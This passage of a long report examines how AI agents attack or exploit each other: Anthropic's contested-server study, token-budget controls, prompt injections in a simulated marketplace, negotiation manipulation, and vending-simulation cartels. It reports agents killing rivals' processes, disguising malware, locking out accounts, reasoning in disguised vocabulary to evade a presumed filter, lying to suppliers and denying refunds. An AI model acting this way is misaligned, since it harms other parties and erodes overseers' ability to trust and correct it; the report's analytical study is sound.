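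Only one case involved an agent attacking other agents. A researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" stored in an online document that the researcher could still edit, then added a special day on which Ash should try to make other agents shut down. Ash sent Flux manipulative emails. Ash refused instructions planted in the document about half the time, but it eventually complied in every case after the researcher reworded them. The case shows how a competitor might turn an agent against its colleagues, but because the hostile goal came from a person, it doesn't show that agents do this by themselves.

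### What the agents refused

The agents resisted several other kinds of attack. One agent refused to broadcast a hidden instruction to other agents, even when the researcher encoded it, put it in an image or claimed that the safety settings were off. Ash refused to forge the sender of an email. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to change a bank account number by editing stored emails directly. Both Claude agents rejected a message from someone who claimed to be their real owner and to have lost the owner's Discord account to an impostor. But their check was weak, because they asked the supposedly stolen account to confirm that it was genuine.

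In these cases, the agents could recognise familiar wrongdoing, such as forgery or impersonation, but a request to remember a conversation or keep a discussion going has no such warning sign. Shapira and colleagues found that agents complied with most requests from strangers that didn't look harmful, even when the requests didn't benefit the owner. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may therefore do little to protect its owner's resources.

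### A budget the agent cannot change

If an agent can't tell when someone is wasting its resources, another program has to control how much it uses. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) designed such a system in *Bounded Autonomy*. A trusted program, called the host, tracks resource use in records that neither the agent nor an attacker can alter. Every call to a model or tool has to go through the host.

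Before each model call, the host counts the tokens in the request, adds the maximum length of the reply, and sets that many tokens aside. After the call, it deducts the tokens actually used and releases the rest. The agent can't start a call that might exceed its limit, so its total use stays within the limit as long as the host and the token counts are reliable.

The host also divides the task into a fixed plan of steps, each with its own tools and budget. It bases the budgets on records of honest runs, with some allowance for runs that used unusually large amounts of resources. An agent can change how it carries out a step, but it can't add steps or get a second budget by starting again. Otherwise an attacker could cause repeated failures and get a new budget each time.

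Before it opens the next step, the host checks external state to confirm that the last one is complete. For a refund, it would look for the transaction in the shop's database and ignore any claim by the agent or a tool that the refund had gone through. It then replaces the step's conversation with a short set of facts so that the history doesn't keep growing throughout the task.

Ten per cent of the total budget is a reserve for recovery. If a step runs out of tokens or seems stuck, the host freezes it, rebuilds the conversation from facts it has verified, and lets the agent continue on the reserve. An agent gets at most three recovery attempts per task, and nothing refills the reserve.

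### Savings and costs

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 customer-service tasks in areas such as airlines, retail and telecoms. They compared it with an agent that had the same plan but no budgets, completion checks or reserve. On ordinary tasks, the system added almost no overhead. With Qwen3.8-Flash, both agents completed 76% of tasks, and the system used 0.2% more tokens. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the system completed 86% of tasks and the other agent 83%, and the system used 1.4% fewer tokens.

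Results in individual areas differed from the averages. Qwen's success rate rose by ten percentage points on airline tasks and fell by five on retail ones, but each change amounts to about two tasks. Token use on telecom tasks rose by 9.1% with Qwen and 4.6% with DeepSeek, so a firm whose work resembles those tasks would use modestly more tokens even when nobody attacks it.

The researchers then tried three attacks: up to four long messages that told the agent to keep full records, one very long tool result, and up to four false timeout errors. The table shows the results for Qwen with each attack at its strongest setting.

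| Attack | Tokens per task without controls | Tokens per task with controls | Saving | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated long messages | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% to 43% |
| One very long tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points lower |
| False timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% to 48% |

Without an attack, the uncontrolled agent used 179,400 tokens per task. The long tool result added more than 730,000. The inserted text was 512 kibibytes long, or about 131,000 tokens at four characters per token, so the increase is roughly what reading it five or six times would add. The four repeated messages contained the same total amount of text but added only 95,000 tokens, and *Bounded Autonomy* does not explain the difference. The timeout errors added few tokens, so there was little to save. DeepSeek's results were similar, with a saving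 of about 74% on the long tool result and much smaller savings on the other two attacks.

In the first row, the controls saved 61,900 tokens per task, but the agent completed 43% of its tasks instead of 57%. Alder gains a great deal if Birch misses a deadline but nothing from Birch's token bill, so a strict budget could help Alder win. The reserve prevents much worse losses. Averaged over all strengths of the three attacks, the controlled agent completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the reserve and only 21% to 31% without it.

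Separate budgets would still help Birch with Alder's questions. The agent would stop answering once it had used up the allowance for them, leaving the 300,000 tokens for the bid untouched. But Birch would have to design the plan so that the bid doesn't depend on answering every question. Otherwise, the host would wait for a step that Alder could prolong indefinitely. The host can check that the bid has been submitted, but it can't easily check that the price is sensible.

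All three attacks were fixed in advance and didn't adapt to the defence. The experiments on jailbreaks showed that such tests can make a defence look stronger than it is. A rival that learned the size of Birch's budgets might target the step that uses the most resources, or provoke three failures early to use up the recovery attempts. Chen and colleagues didn't test an attack in which the agent writes the filler itself, as in *Beyond Max Tokens*. The spending limit should hold there too, but the agent might not finish the task.

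## Claude agents with incompatible tasks on one server

Almost every attack described so far began with a person who told an agent to attack or trained it to win. In its August 2026 study of Claude agents, Anthropic instead gave three agents on the same server ordinary programming jobs that could not all succeed. Agents on every model it tested began to sabotage each other.

### Three migrations of one program

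The server ran an application's Python backend, the part that answers requests out of the user's sight. Three agents each had to move it to a different programming language, one to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. They worked from separate virtual machines, or simulated computers, and ran in Claude Code, the company's programming harness. All three used the same model, and none knew at the start that the others existed. There were 120 four-hour runs for each model. The models included Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, the newer Opus 4.8, and two versions of Mythos, the company's most capable line at the time.

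No instruction mentioned a competitor, but the tasks made the agents rivals because only one language could replace Python. The agents were also able to attack each other. One noted in its reasoning that it had root access, meaning administrator rights to change any program or account on the machine.

### How a conflict developed

Anthropic quotes from several runs without reproducing any in full, but its account suggests how they usually went. The Rust agent, for example, installs its new backend on the server and later finds the TypeScript version running in its place. It puts its own version back, and that disappears too. Agents on all the models quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. The suspicion was reasonable, since somebody did keep undoing their work, but a colleague with different instructions would have left the same traces. The agents started to retaliate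 without ruling out that possibility.

The simplest sabotage was to kill a rival's processes. Some agents used scripts that repeatedly found and killed them, so the rival could no longer recover by restarting its backend.

Agents also disguised their actions. One on Opus 4.8 planned to make its killing script look like a system health monitor and to put random characters in the name, so that a rival searching for a known name would miss it. A Rust agent on Opus 4.6 planned to have its backend identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that the TypeScript agent's watchdog, which checked whether the right backend was running, would leave it alone. Other agents planted malicious code that appeared to belong to someone else, which could turn two rivals against each other and would mislead a human investigator.

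Some of the malware copied itself, though the study doesn't explain how. Copying is useful on a contested server because one surviving copy can restore those that a rival has deleted.

The most drastic step an agent could take was to cut off its rivals' access by removing their administrator rights, locking their accounts or blocking their remote log-ins. An agent can restart a process that a rival has ended, but it can't continue if it can't log in.

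An agent could consider a lockout without believing that it had an enemy. In one reasoning trace, Mythos Preview called a lockout "very aggressive" and potentially harmful to "real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless series of competing installations that would make the server unusable. Telling agents that the others mean no harm might prevent some of the sabotage, but an agent could still decide that someone had to end the dispute and that it could do so.

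A rival could exploit these reactions. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says an attacker could change the shared environment to make an agent conclude that it is under attack, without compromising the agent itself. If Birch had two agents on one server and Alder found a way to stop one agent's programs, that agent might blame the other. Nobody appears to have tested this.

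### How the runs ended

The study sorts the runs into four outcomes. A run ended by force when one agent locked the others out, by passivity when all but one refused to continue, and by truce when all three agreed on a resolution, such as standing down. The remaining runs were unresolved when time ran out.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

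Agents that made a truce had usually worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions. Many apologized in shared files or in the notes attached to code changes, removed their malicious programs and asked for a human to step in. One agent on Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had acted with integrity, while it had "behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (its disguised background program). Krell told TechRadar that the agents did not report their malicious actions to their operators. That may be true of runs that ended by force, but it's hard to reconcile with these apologies.

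The study classifies runs by how they ended, so the 98% figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5 was peaceful throughout. In some runs with both Mythos models, one agent locked the others out, later restored their access and then agreed to a truce. The study counts these runs as truces. If Alder's agent locked Birch's agent out of a shared tender server at four o'clock on Friday and apologised at six, that would also count as a truce, even though Birch would have missed the deadline.

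Anthropic concludes that models do not necessarily get better at settling conflicts as their other abilities improve, and that a more capable model may resort to force sooner. It blames the older models' results partly on their failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

Another experiment in the study supports this explanation. Groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text adventure game together. In groups of 80, agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes but merged very few, often because the changes conflicted. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because they kept to their own files. These newer models may have learned to avoid interfering with each other more than to work together. On the contested server they couldn't do that, because all three agents needed the same backend.

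### Tournaments, and what the losers gave up

In several runs, agents on Mythos 5 settled the dispute with a tournament. They tested how well the application performed in each language and agreed that the winner would take over the backend.

In the example Anthropic quotes, the Rust agent expected Rust to win and described its proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also warned itself not to appear to be picking a measure that favoured it. Programs in Rust tend to run fast, so a performance test favoured Rust. A test of how easily the firm's programmers could maintain the code might have produced a different winner. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted defeat, handed over the codebase and abandoned the tasks their users had given them.

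A blog post, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), argues that the truce succeeded but sacrificed the interests of two of the three users. This is a little unfair to the agents, since only one language could be chosen and two users would have been disappointed anyway. A stronger objection is that the agents made a choice that belonged to the users. When agents stop and ask for a human, the users can still decide. A user who wanted Go because the staff already knew it would have had good reason to reject a performance test, but that user's agent had already conceded.

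A tournament can therefore have much the same effect as an attack. The Rust agent in this example chose a test that it expected would make its rivals give up their tasks, and it locked no accounts. Alder's agent could similarly propose that the supplier with the larger laundry should take the hospital contract. If Birch's agent agreed and withdrew, Birch would lose the contract just as it would if its agent had run out of tokens. A ban on sabotage would not prevent this, so Birch would need a rule that its agent may not withdraw without asking.

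Anderson considers how readily an agent will drop its own task for one that a group prefers to be an important open question. He reports OpenAI's view that training agents to work under a coordinating agent helped make them defer to one another in the attack on Hugging Face. Competitive training might cause the opposite problem, making an agent resist exploitation but also cling to its goal and become harder for people to correct. Both problems appeared in the server experiment, where agents running on the same model fought for their tasks and then gave them up too easily.

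A truce also depends on whether an agent can recognise bad faith. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. But the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. The Go agent had no similar way to check the Rust agent's reasons for proposing a performance test.

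### A conflict that nobody designed

Anthropic says behaviour seen in real-world deployment inspired the server experiment, but the study doesn't identify the case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks published two months before the study, describes a likely candidate and uses the same term, "multiagent turf wars".

Mythos 5 agents were working on maths problems. A fault in their harness sometimes started several of them in the same directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests to other software. Many killed other agents' processes and tried to protect their own. They gave new processes misleading names, launched decoys and wrote background scripts that killed duplicates.

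Some agents also wrongly thought that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and stopping processes when it found certain words, so they tried to reason in what they called a "disguised vocabulary". This reaction is worrying because people rely partly on an agent's written reasoning to find out what it is doing. A conflict between agents could make that reasoning less informative, even if none of them set out to deceive a human.

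This case answers one objection to the server experiment, since nobody planned the conflict and nothing suggests that the tasks were incompatible. But it is a single case, which Anthropic found by monitoring most of its internal traffic, including ordinary work and evaluations. Anthropic calls such conflicts very rare, but that estimate comes from one company's internal use and may not apply to a business that runs many agents with separate owners on the same machines.

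Other incidents add little evidence about rivalry. The break-ins at outside organisations during Claude's security tests each involved a single instance of the model, according to Anthropic. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, instances of Mythos 5 cooperated without permission. According to Anderson, they used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs, and some used accounts that other agents had created. Whether a model helps or attacks its copies therefore probably depends heavily on the agents' goals and the resources they share.

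### How much the set-up contributed

The server experiment can't show how often agents fight in practice, because the researchers chose tasks that were bound to conflict. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* calls it closer to a stress test and warns against treating the 98% as a rate for real systems. This criticism matters less for what the experiment shows about how agents act once they are in conflict.

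Anthropic did not test agents that had been warned that other people's agents might be on the server, or agents with weaker accounts, and either change may have affected some of the results. A warned agent could have asked about the others before it retaliated. Without administrator rights, an agent could not have locked anyone out, which is one reason security specialists recommend separate accounts with limited powers. The study therefore can't show whether the sabotage came mainly from the model's tendencies or from the tools and information it had.

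The blog post suggests that, inside one firm, a coordinator with real authority could have taken the simpler precaution of choosing a language before the agents began. Alder and Birch have no common manager who could do this. The hospital group could set rules for its tender server, but it would have no say over the goals either supplier gave its agent.

Using identical models could have affected the results in either direction. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents began building a game at the same time, 18 created a code branch with the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, all the agents defected at once. Copies might therefore escalate together, but they might also find the same compromise and trust each other's apologies. A Mythos 5 agent that faced two Opus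 4.6 agents might well reach a truce less often than 98% of the time. All the agents in this experiment were Claudes, whereas Anthropic expects agents in real-world use to behave in more varied ways and presumably expects some of them to be other models.

The agents may also have suspected that they were being tested, which might have given them an extra reason to apologise and call for a human. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 considers whether it is being tested somewhat more often than many earlier Claude models. However, when researchers altered the model's internal activity to reduce this suspicion, its behaviour in the company's main safety tests did not change dramatically. The server study doesn't include a similar check.

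Anthropic designed the experiment, tested its own models and judged the outcomes, and it published the results without a technical paper, code or full transcripts. The findings are unflattering, since every model committed sabotage and the company's most capable ones sometimes locked others out. But its newest Mythos model also has the most favourable headline figure, and outsiders can't check how the company classified the runs. No outside team appears to have repeated the experiment. Developers' own reports also offer little to compare it with. Anderson notes that, apart from some basic ability tests for Claude Opus 5, the only multi-agent evaluation in system cards is Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market.

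### Congestion in the job queue

Agents can also block each other without sabotage, as the study's job-queue experiment shows. In one run, agents that could not communicate flooded the queue with 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one per 20,500 requests.

A small number of agents can produce a flood of this size. One program making 30 requests a second sends 108,000 an hour, so ten of them would reach the flood's total in a little over two hours.

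A simple model shows why agents would do this. Suppose the system gives each free slot to a request picked at random. An agent that sends *r* of the *R* requests made each second gets a share *r*/*R* of the slots. If three agents each send one request a second, each gets a third. If one of them sends 30 a second, it gets 30/32 of the slots, about 94%. Once the other two do the same, each is back to a third, but the system has to handle 90 requests a second instead of three. An agent that then went back to one request a second by itself would get only 1/61 of the slots, less than 2%.

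Anthropic attributes the flood to the similarity of the agents, which all came up with the same solution. A more varied group might have included some that waited. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted without the flood. The system may have had so little capacity that it would have rejected most jobs anyway, so the figures don't show how much work the agents lost because of the flood.

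One way to distinguish attack from congestion is to ask whether an action would still help the agent if it had no effect on the others. Frequent requests would still help the agent catch a slot as soon as it becomes free, while ending a rival's process serves only to stop the rival. By this test, the agents on the contested server attacked each other, although they originally wanted only to finish a migration. The 171 questions in the laundry tender also count as an attack, since Alder's agent has no use for the answers.

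The two problems need different remedies. In the simple model, if each agent were limited to one request a second, each would still get a third of the slots, as during the flood, and the system would receive 87 fewer requests a second. But an attacker would have a reason to get around such a limit, for example by opening more accounts. Anthropic also suggests a forum where agents could agree on how to share a resource, although it expects the results to depend on the agents' instructions and on how cooperative the model is. Sellers could use the same forum to agree on prices.

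Congestion can also lead to attacks. The maths agents were competing for a limited number of requests when they began to kill each other's processes. The agents in the job queue only asked more often, but it is unclear from the study whether they could have stopped the others' programs.

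## Competing seller agents in simulated markets

The Claude agents on the contested server could reach each other's programs and accounts. Sellers in a market rarely can, but they may not need to, because the buyer decides who wins. If the hospital group has its own agent choose the laundry, Alder can win the contract by deceiving that agent. Birch's agent might submit a perfect bid and still lose, and Birch may never learn why, because it doesn't see what Alder wrote to the buyer. This is an attack on a rival agent only in a loose sense, since the deceived agent belongs to the buyer. But Birch loses the contract, and protecting its own agent would not help.

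### A market with agents on both sides

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mostly at Microsoft, for studying how buying agents choose. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the smaller had 33 customers and 99 businesses, each represented by an agent. The invented businesses were Mexican restaurants in one set of experiments and contractors in another.

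A customer's agent could search the listings, write to businesses and pay for an offer. It had to find one to three particular items and one or two extras, such as parking or live music, at the lowest price. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. The customer's gain was therefore

value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the items cost $20 on average, so that the right order is worth $40. A restaurant that has everything and charges $18 leaves the customer $22 better off. One that charges $18 but has no parking leaves the customer $18 worse off, so a seller that lies its way into a sale can do more harm than if the customer had bought nothing.

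The researchers tested some smaller open models and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When all the sellers were honest and the models received a shortlist of the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came close to the best possible result for customers.

### False credentials and planted instructions

Bansal and colleagues then let businesses manipulate buyers through their public descriptions, which the buyers' agents read when they searched. Three tactics were familiar from advertising aimed at people: invented awards and certificates, invented reviews and customer numbers, and warnings that nearby competitors were unsafe. The other two were prompt injections. The basic one posed as a system instruction to always choose this business. The stronger one announced an emergency and claimed that competitors were closed or under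 criminal investigation.

The table shows the average payments that manipulative and honest businesses received, out of a possible 3.0. It combines results from the researchers' paper and an accompanying post, Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025). The last column comes from a separate test of how often the buyer's agent accepted the first offer it received.

| Buyer's model | Prompt injection | False credentials and reviews | Chose the first offer |
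|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Stronger version diverted some payments | Little effect | 87% |
| GPT-4o | Diverted all payments | Some increase for the manipulator | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Diverted all payments | Clear increase for the manipulator | 80% |
| Qwen3-4B | Diverted all payments | Clear increase for the manipulator | 100% |

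The paper makes a slightly more cautious claim about the three weakest models, that injections "often" diverted all payments. For Gemini, it reports that the stronger injection reduced the average payment in the restaurant market to 1.6. This probably refers to payments to honest restaurants, in which case they lost up to 47% of what they could have earned. According to the paper, GPT-4.1 also resisted most of the tactics, but a chart caption in the post calls it significantly more vulnerable than Gemini.

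The invented awards and reviews may matter more in the long run than the injections. A developer can train a model to ignore instructions in a business description, but a buyer's agent has to consider awards and reviews to some extent, because honest sellers have them too. To find the false ones, the agent would have to check with whoever issued them.

Lying was unusually safe in the simulated market because neither the agents nor the market learned from earlier purchases, so a restaurant that invented an award never lost repeat customers over it. On the other hand, all the manipulative texts were fixed in advance. Newer models resist such texts better, but the experiments with attacking models showed that an attacker can do much more when it adapts to its target.

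### The first offer usually wins

Every model that completed purchases strongly favoured the first offer. Depending on the model and the market, agents chose it 60% to 100% of the time, and they rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. GPT-4.1 had the weakest bias, but in the contractor market it still chose the first offer 4.5 times as often as the third (60% versus 13.3%).

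A buyer agent that stops looking once it has an acceptable offer rewards speed. Suppose three restaurants can fill an order, and two reply within three seconds at $20. The third needs ten seconds to reply and would charge $16. If the agent pays after three seconds, the third restaurant's lower price makes no difference. Its owner would gain more from replying faster than from improving the food or cutting the price further.

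The bias also gives sellers a new reason to slow each other down. A delay of a few seconds could be enough, so a seller would not need to exhaust a competitor's whole token budget. Alder's agent could send Birch's agent a long question whenever a customer was likely to write to Birch's agent. Nobody appears to have tried this in the simulated market, but it would combine two weaknesses that researchers have shown separately.

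The size of the bias is uncertain. The published rates for first and third offers are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 choices. Three customers in each of five runs would give 15 choices, and would also explain why a business could receive at most three payments in the manipulation test. How much the bias harms customers is also unclear. In a related test of whether agents prefer businesses at the top of a list, the three businesses were identical. If the three offers were also equally good, an agent lost nothing by taking the first.

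In another experiment, Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100. Total gain fell by 65.4% for customers represented by Claude Sonnet 4, 44% for those represented by GPT-5, and 4.3% for those represented by GPT-4o. The researchers think that agents with more results wrote to more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early, poor offer from one of them. But long lists may also have confused the agents, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

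A market operator could remove most of this advantage by holding all offers until a set time. The laundry tender already works this way, because the hospital group compares the bids after Friday's deadline. A deadline is less practical when the buyer wants something quickly, such as lunch.

### Odd arguments that produce a loss

A follow-up, *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), reversed the roles and had buyers manipulate a seller. The seller had ten coffee beans and valued each at $4. The buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8, and the two had five turns to agree. Any price between $4 and $8 per bean benefited both. When GPT-5 played both sides for 1,000 rounds without special instructions, no deal fell outside that range.

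The researchers then gave the buyer roughly 30,000 unusual tactics written by a language model, about 12 for each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles. In one, the buyer claimed that it was mathematically impossible for its payment software to exceed a certain price. In others, it cited an invented treaty or treated the beans as hostages. Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2% of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5% and Qwen3-4B in 17.1%.

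Huang and colleagues suggest that safety training covers tricks that work on people, such as false authority and extreme opening offers, and that the models recognised these tricks. An absurd claim, in their view, has no familiar answer, so a helpful model tries to accommodate it. This explanation is plausible, but the post's claim that such tactics "consistently" beat leading models is too strong for a rate of one in 200.

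Even a low success rate would not protect a seller from a persistent competitor. If Alder's agent posed as 200 different customers and each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, it would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995^200) of getting at least one sale below cost. It could improve on those odds by reusing tactics that had worked before. The seller can defend itself simply by having its harness reject any sale below $4, whatever the model has agreed to. The choice between sellers is harder to protect this way, because no single number separates a good restaurant from a bad one.

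### Vending machines in competition

In these experiments, the researchers wrote the manipulative texts or told the agents to use them. Vending-Bench, a test by the San Francisco company Andon Labs, lets the model choose its own tactics. Each agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, finding suppliers, negotiating, setting prices and answering customers. According to TechFeed, agents are scored only on their final bank balance, and a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

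In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location, which leads to price wars, according to the description Futurism quotes. The agents can also email each other, trade goods and send money. This lets them compete, cooperate or cheat, and they have no instructions about which to do.

In tests from February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers and recruited three competitors into an agreement to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World. Anderson writes that Claude models in the Arena also threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds.

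Most of this conduct harms suppliers, who are lied to, or customers, who pay for the cartels and withheld refunds. Only the threats are clearly aimed at competitors. But an agent can also use a cartel against the other members, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in July 2026 in a contest with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The agents knew that their competitors were AIs but not which models, because they all used human names.

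All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Suppose customers buy 300 drinks and always choose the cheapest machine. If all three agents had kept the agreement and sold 100 drinks each, each would have made a profit of $65. By charging one cent less, Sol would have sold all 300 and made $192. Real customers wouldn't all switch machines to save a cent, so the actual gain was probably smaller.

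Sol's promise misled competitors about the market, much as Alder's false price bulletin did, and they set their prices too high as a result. These competitors were also trying to overcharge customers, but the method would work equally well against an honest competitor that relied on a promise.

The Claude agents in Anthropic's pricing experiment also agreed on minimum prices. In theory, competition between sellers with identical costs should drive the price down to cost. In the first round, one agent proposed coordination because a price war would destroy everyone's margin.

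### Whether cheating paid

TechFeed reports that Sol finished the July contest with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, but that was its average when it ran a business without competitors. Sol won after undercutting a price it had agreed to, but the final balances don't show how much that contributed to its win.

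TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, while Sol paid $655 and still won. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens and carried no clear penalty. Opus 5 had seemed less likely than Sol to do this, because Anthropic had just reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among the company's recent models.

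An earlier contest suggests that an agent can win without cheating. Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* reports Sam Altman's claim that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. As OpenAI's chief executive, Altman has an obvious interest in that comparison. All these results also come from few runs, and the models differed in general business skill as well as honesty.

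The agents may also have behaved worse than they would in a real shop. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that they knew they were in a simulation. However, Andon Labs' co-founder doubts that models separate simulations from real situations as reliably as people do. The same article notes that misconduct was more pronounced in the Arena than when an agent ran a business alone, which suggests that competition and the ability to contact rivals made it worse.

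### When resistance turns into aggression

Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed Claude's conduct in the Arena to two kinds of training, one specific to business and one meant to protect the model by teaching it to resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training, he writes, the behaviour disappeared.

In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a May 2026 post, Andon Labs found no deceptive or power-seeking acts by the model. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often than before, and it earned less. Anthropic had removed both its business training and its training to resist hostile agents. A model that no longer resisted hostile agents might well lose money to them, but the missing business training could also have lowered its earnings. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much each kind of training contributed to the earlier misconduct or higher profits.

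Training a model to resist cheating could also teach it to treat others unfairly. Suppose a model practises against customers who demand refunds for drinks they never bought, and is rewarded for the money it keeps. Refusing a $2 refund saves the same amount whether or not the claim is genuine, so the model has no incentive to distinguish between them unless the training also penalises unfair refusals. Similarly, a seller that expects to be cheated can protect itself by checking a rival's promise or by breaking its own promise first, and the second option may earn more.

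Removing the training may not have removed the inclination to misbehave. According to Andon Labs, Opus 4.8 seemed to avoid misconduct because of the possible consequences. It turned down one price agreement as "risky and probably against the rules". Such a model might behave differently in a market where it expected no punishment. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the next model the company tested, Claude Fable 5, as a step back towards the earlier, more deceptive models. The company thinks models misbehave if their training rewarded misconduct, but find ways to justify it to themselves.

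A model can probably be both hard to deceive and honest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the buyer most resistant to manipulation in the Magentic Marketplace experiments, and on Vending-Bench it rejected collusion because "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains". But ignoring a false claim of an award is easier than surviving a year of hostile negotiation, so these results don't show that Sonnet 4.5 could have competed successfully in the Arena without cheating.

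A developer that wants both qualities would have to measure them separately. Vending-Bench's bank balance doesn't separate them, because it rises by the same amount whether an agent refuses a fraudulent refund request or a legitimate one. A more useful test would mix honest and dishonest customers, suppliers and competitors without telling the agent which were which, then report how much the agent lost to the dishonest ones and how much it harmed the honest ones.

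## Trading algorithms that flood an exchange to slow their rivals

On stock exchanges, automated programs compete for real money under laws that forbid certain attacks, whereas the vending machine contests used simulated money and had no regulator. Most trading programs follow fixed rules, so they are borderline agents, but each one trades for a principal, and one firm's gain is often another's loss. They can easily interfere with each other because every firm's systems have to process the orders that the others send.

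*Quote stuffing* means sending a large number of orders (offers to buy or sell at a stated price) and cancelling them almost at once. The exchange sends every new order and cancellation out to the market as a message. The firm wants its rivals to lose time reading these messages, and doesn't expect to trade on the orders.

### What a few milliseconds are worth

US shares trade on many exchanges at once. A shared system, the Securities Information Processor, collects the best prices from all of them, but it is relatively slow. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs can trade within milliseconds, buy direct feeds from each exchange and work out the best prices themselves.

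Suppose the processor handles 100 messages per millisecond in the order they arrive. An attacker sends 500 orders and cancellations at once, when the queue is empty. The next message waits 5 milliseconds, and a message that arrives *t* milliseconds after the burst waits 5 − *t* milliseconds.

A rival is offering 1,000 shares at $20.00 on one exchange when a buyer on another raises its bid to $20.02. The rival needs 1 millisecond to withdraw its offer once the processor reports the new price. The attacker sees the new price on a direct feed and needs 2 milliseconds to buy the shares, so the rival would normally withdraw in time. But if the price changes 1 millisecond after the burst, the report takes 4 milliseconds to reach the rival, which can't withdraw its offer until 5 milliseconds after the change. By then the attacker has bought the shares, which it sells to the buyer for a profit of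 $20. At 200 such trades a day, it would make $1 million over 250 trading days, before costs.

The burst is difficult to time because the delay shrinks as the queue clears. In this example, the burst has to reach the processor less than 4 milliseconds before the price change. To keep the delay at 5 milliseconds for a whole second, the attacker would have to send about 100,000 messages.

The figures above are invented, but *Quote Stuffing and Market Quality* (Gao and Mizrach, 2017) estimated the real effect on the processor in 2015 and 2016. During a burst, 268 rapid cancellations in one stock added a millisecond to that stock's longest delay, as much as about 80,000 ordinary messages across the market. However, the link between a burst and a delay was statistically significant in only 11% to 15% of episodes, so most bursts may not have noticeably slowed anyone. The share rose to 26% to 30%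 for stocks with more than five episodes in a day.

Firms have made money from the difference between the two kinds of feed. In January 2017, Citadel Securities agreed to pay $22.6 million to settle a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case about profiting from the delay between them, rather than causing it, through two algorithms that handled retail customers' orders.

### How spoofing differs

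*Spoofing* also uses orders that the trader means to cancel, but its purpose is to deceive rivals about supply and demand. Suppose a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares at $20.02 when the best bid is $20.00. The trader places that order, then adds bids for 30,000 shares at slightly lower prices. Other algorithms infer from these bids that the price is about to rise, and one of them buys at $20.02. The trader then cancels the false bids. Traders call this version *layering* because the false orders are stacked at several prices.

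Spoofing is an adversarial input, since it works only if rivals read the orders and believe them. Quote stuffing is resource denial. It works even if every rival knows the orders are worthless, as long as their systems have to process them. A single burst of orders can both mislead rivals and slow them down. *Quote Stuffing* (Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness, 2016) reports that critics of the practice complain mainly about the false picture of supply and demand, not the delay.

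### How often it happened

Exchange data record orders but not motives, so researchers look for bursts too large to be routine. Gao and Mizrach searched Nasdaq's records from 2008 to 2016, minute by minute, for about 7,000 stocks and funds. They looked for messages linked to one another within 50 milliseconds, which only high-frequency firms can manage. To count as an episode, a burst of cancellations had to satisfy

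(*M* − *m*)/*s* ≥ 30

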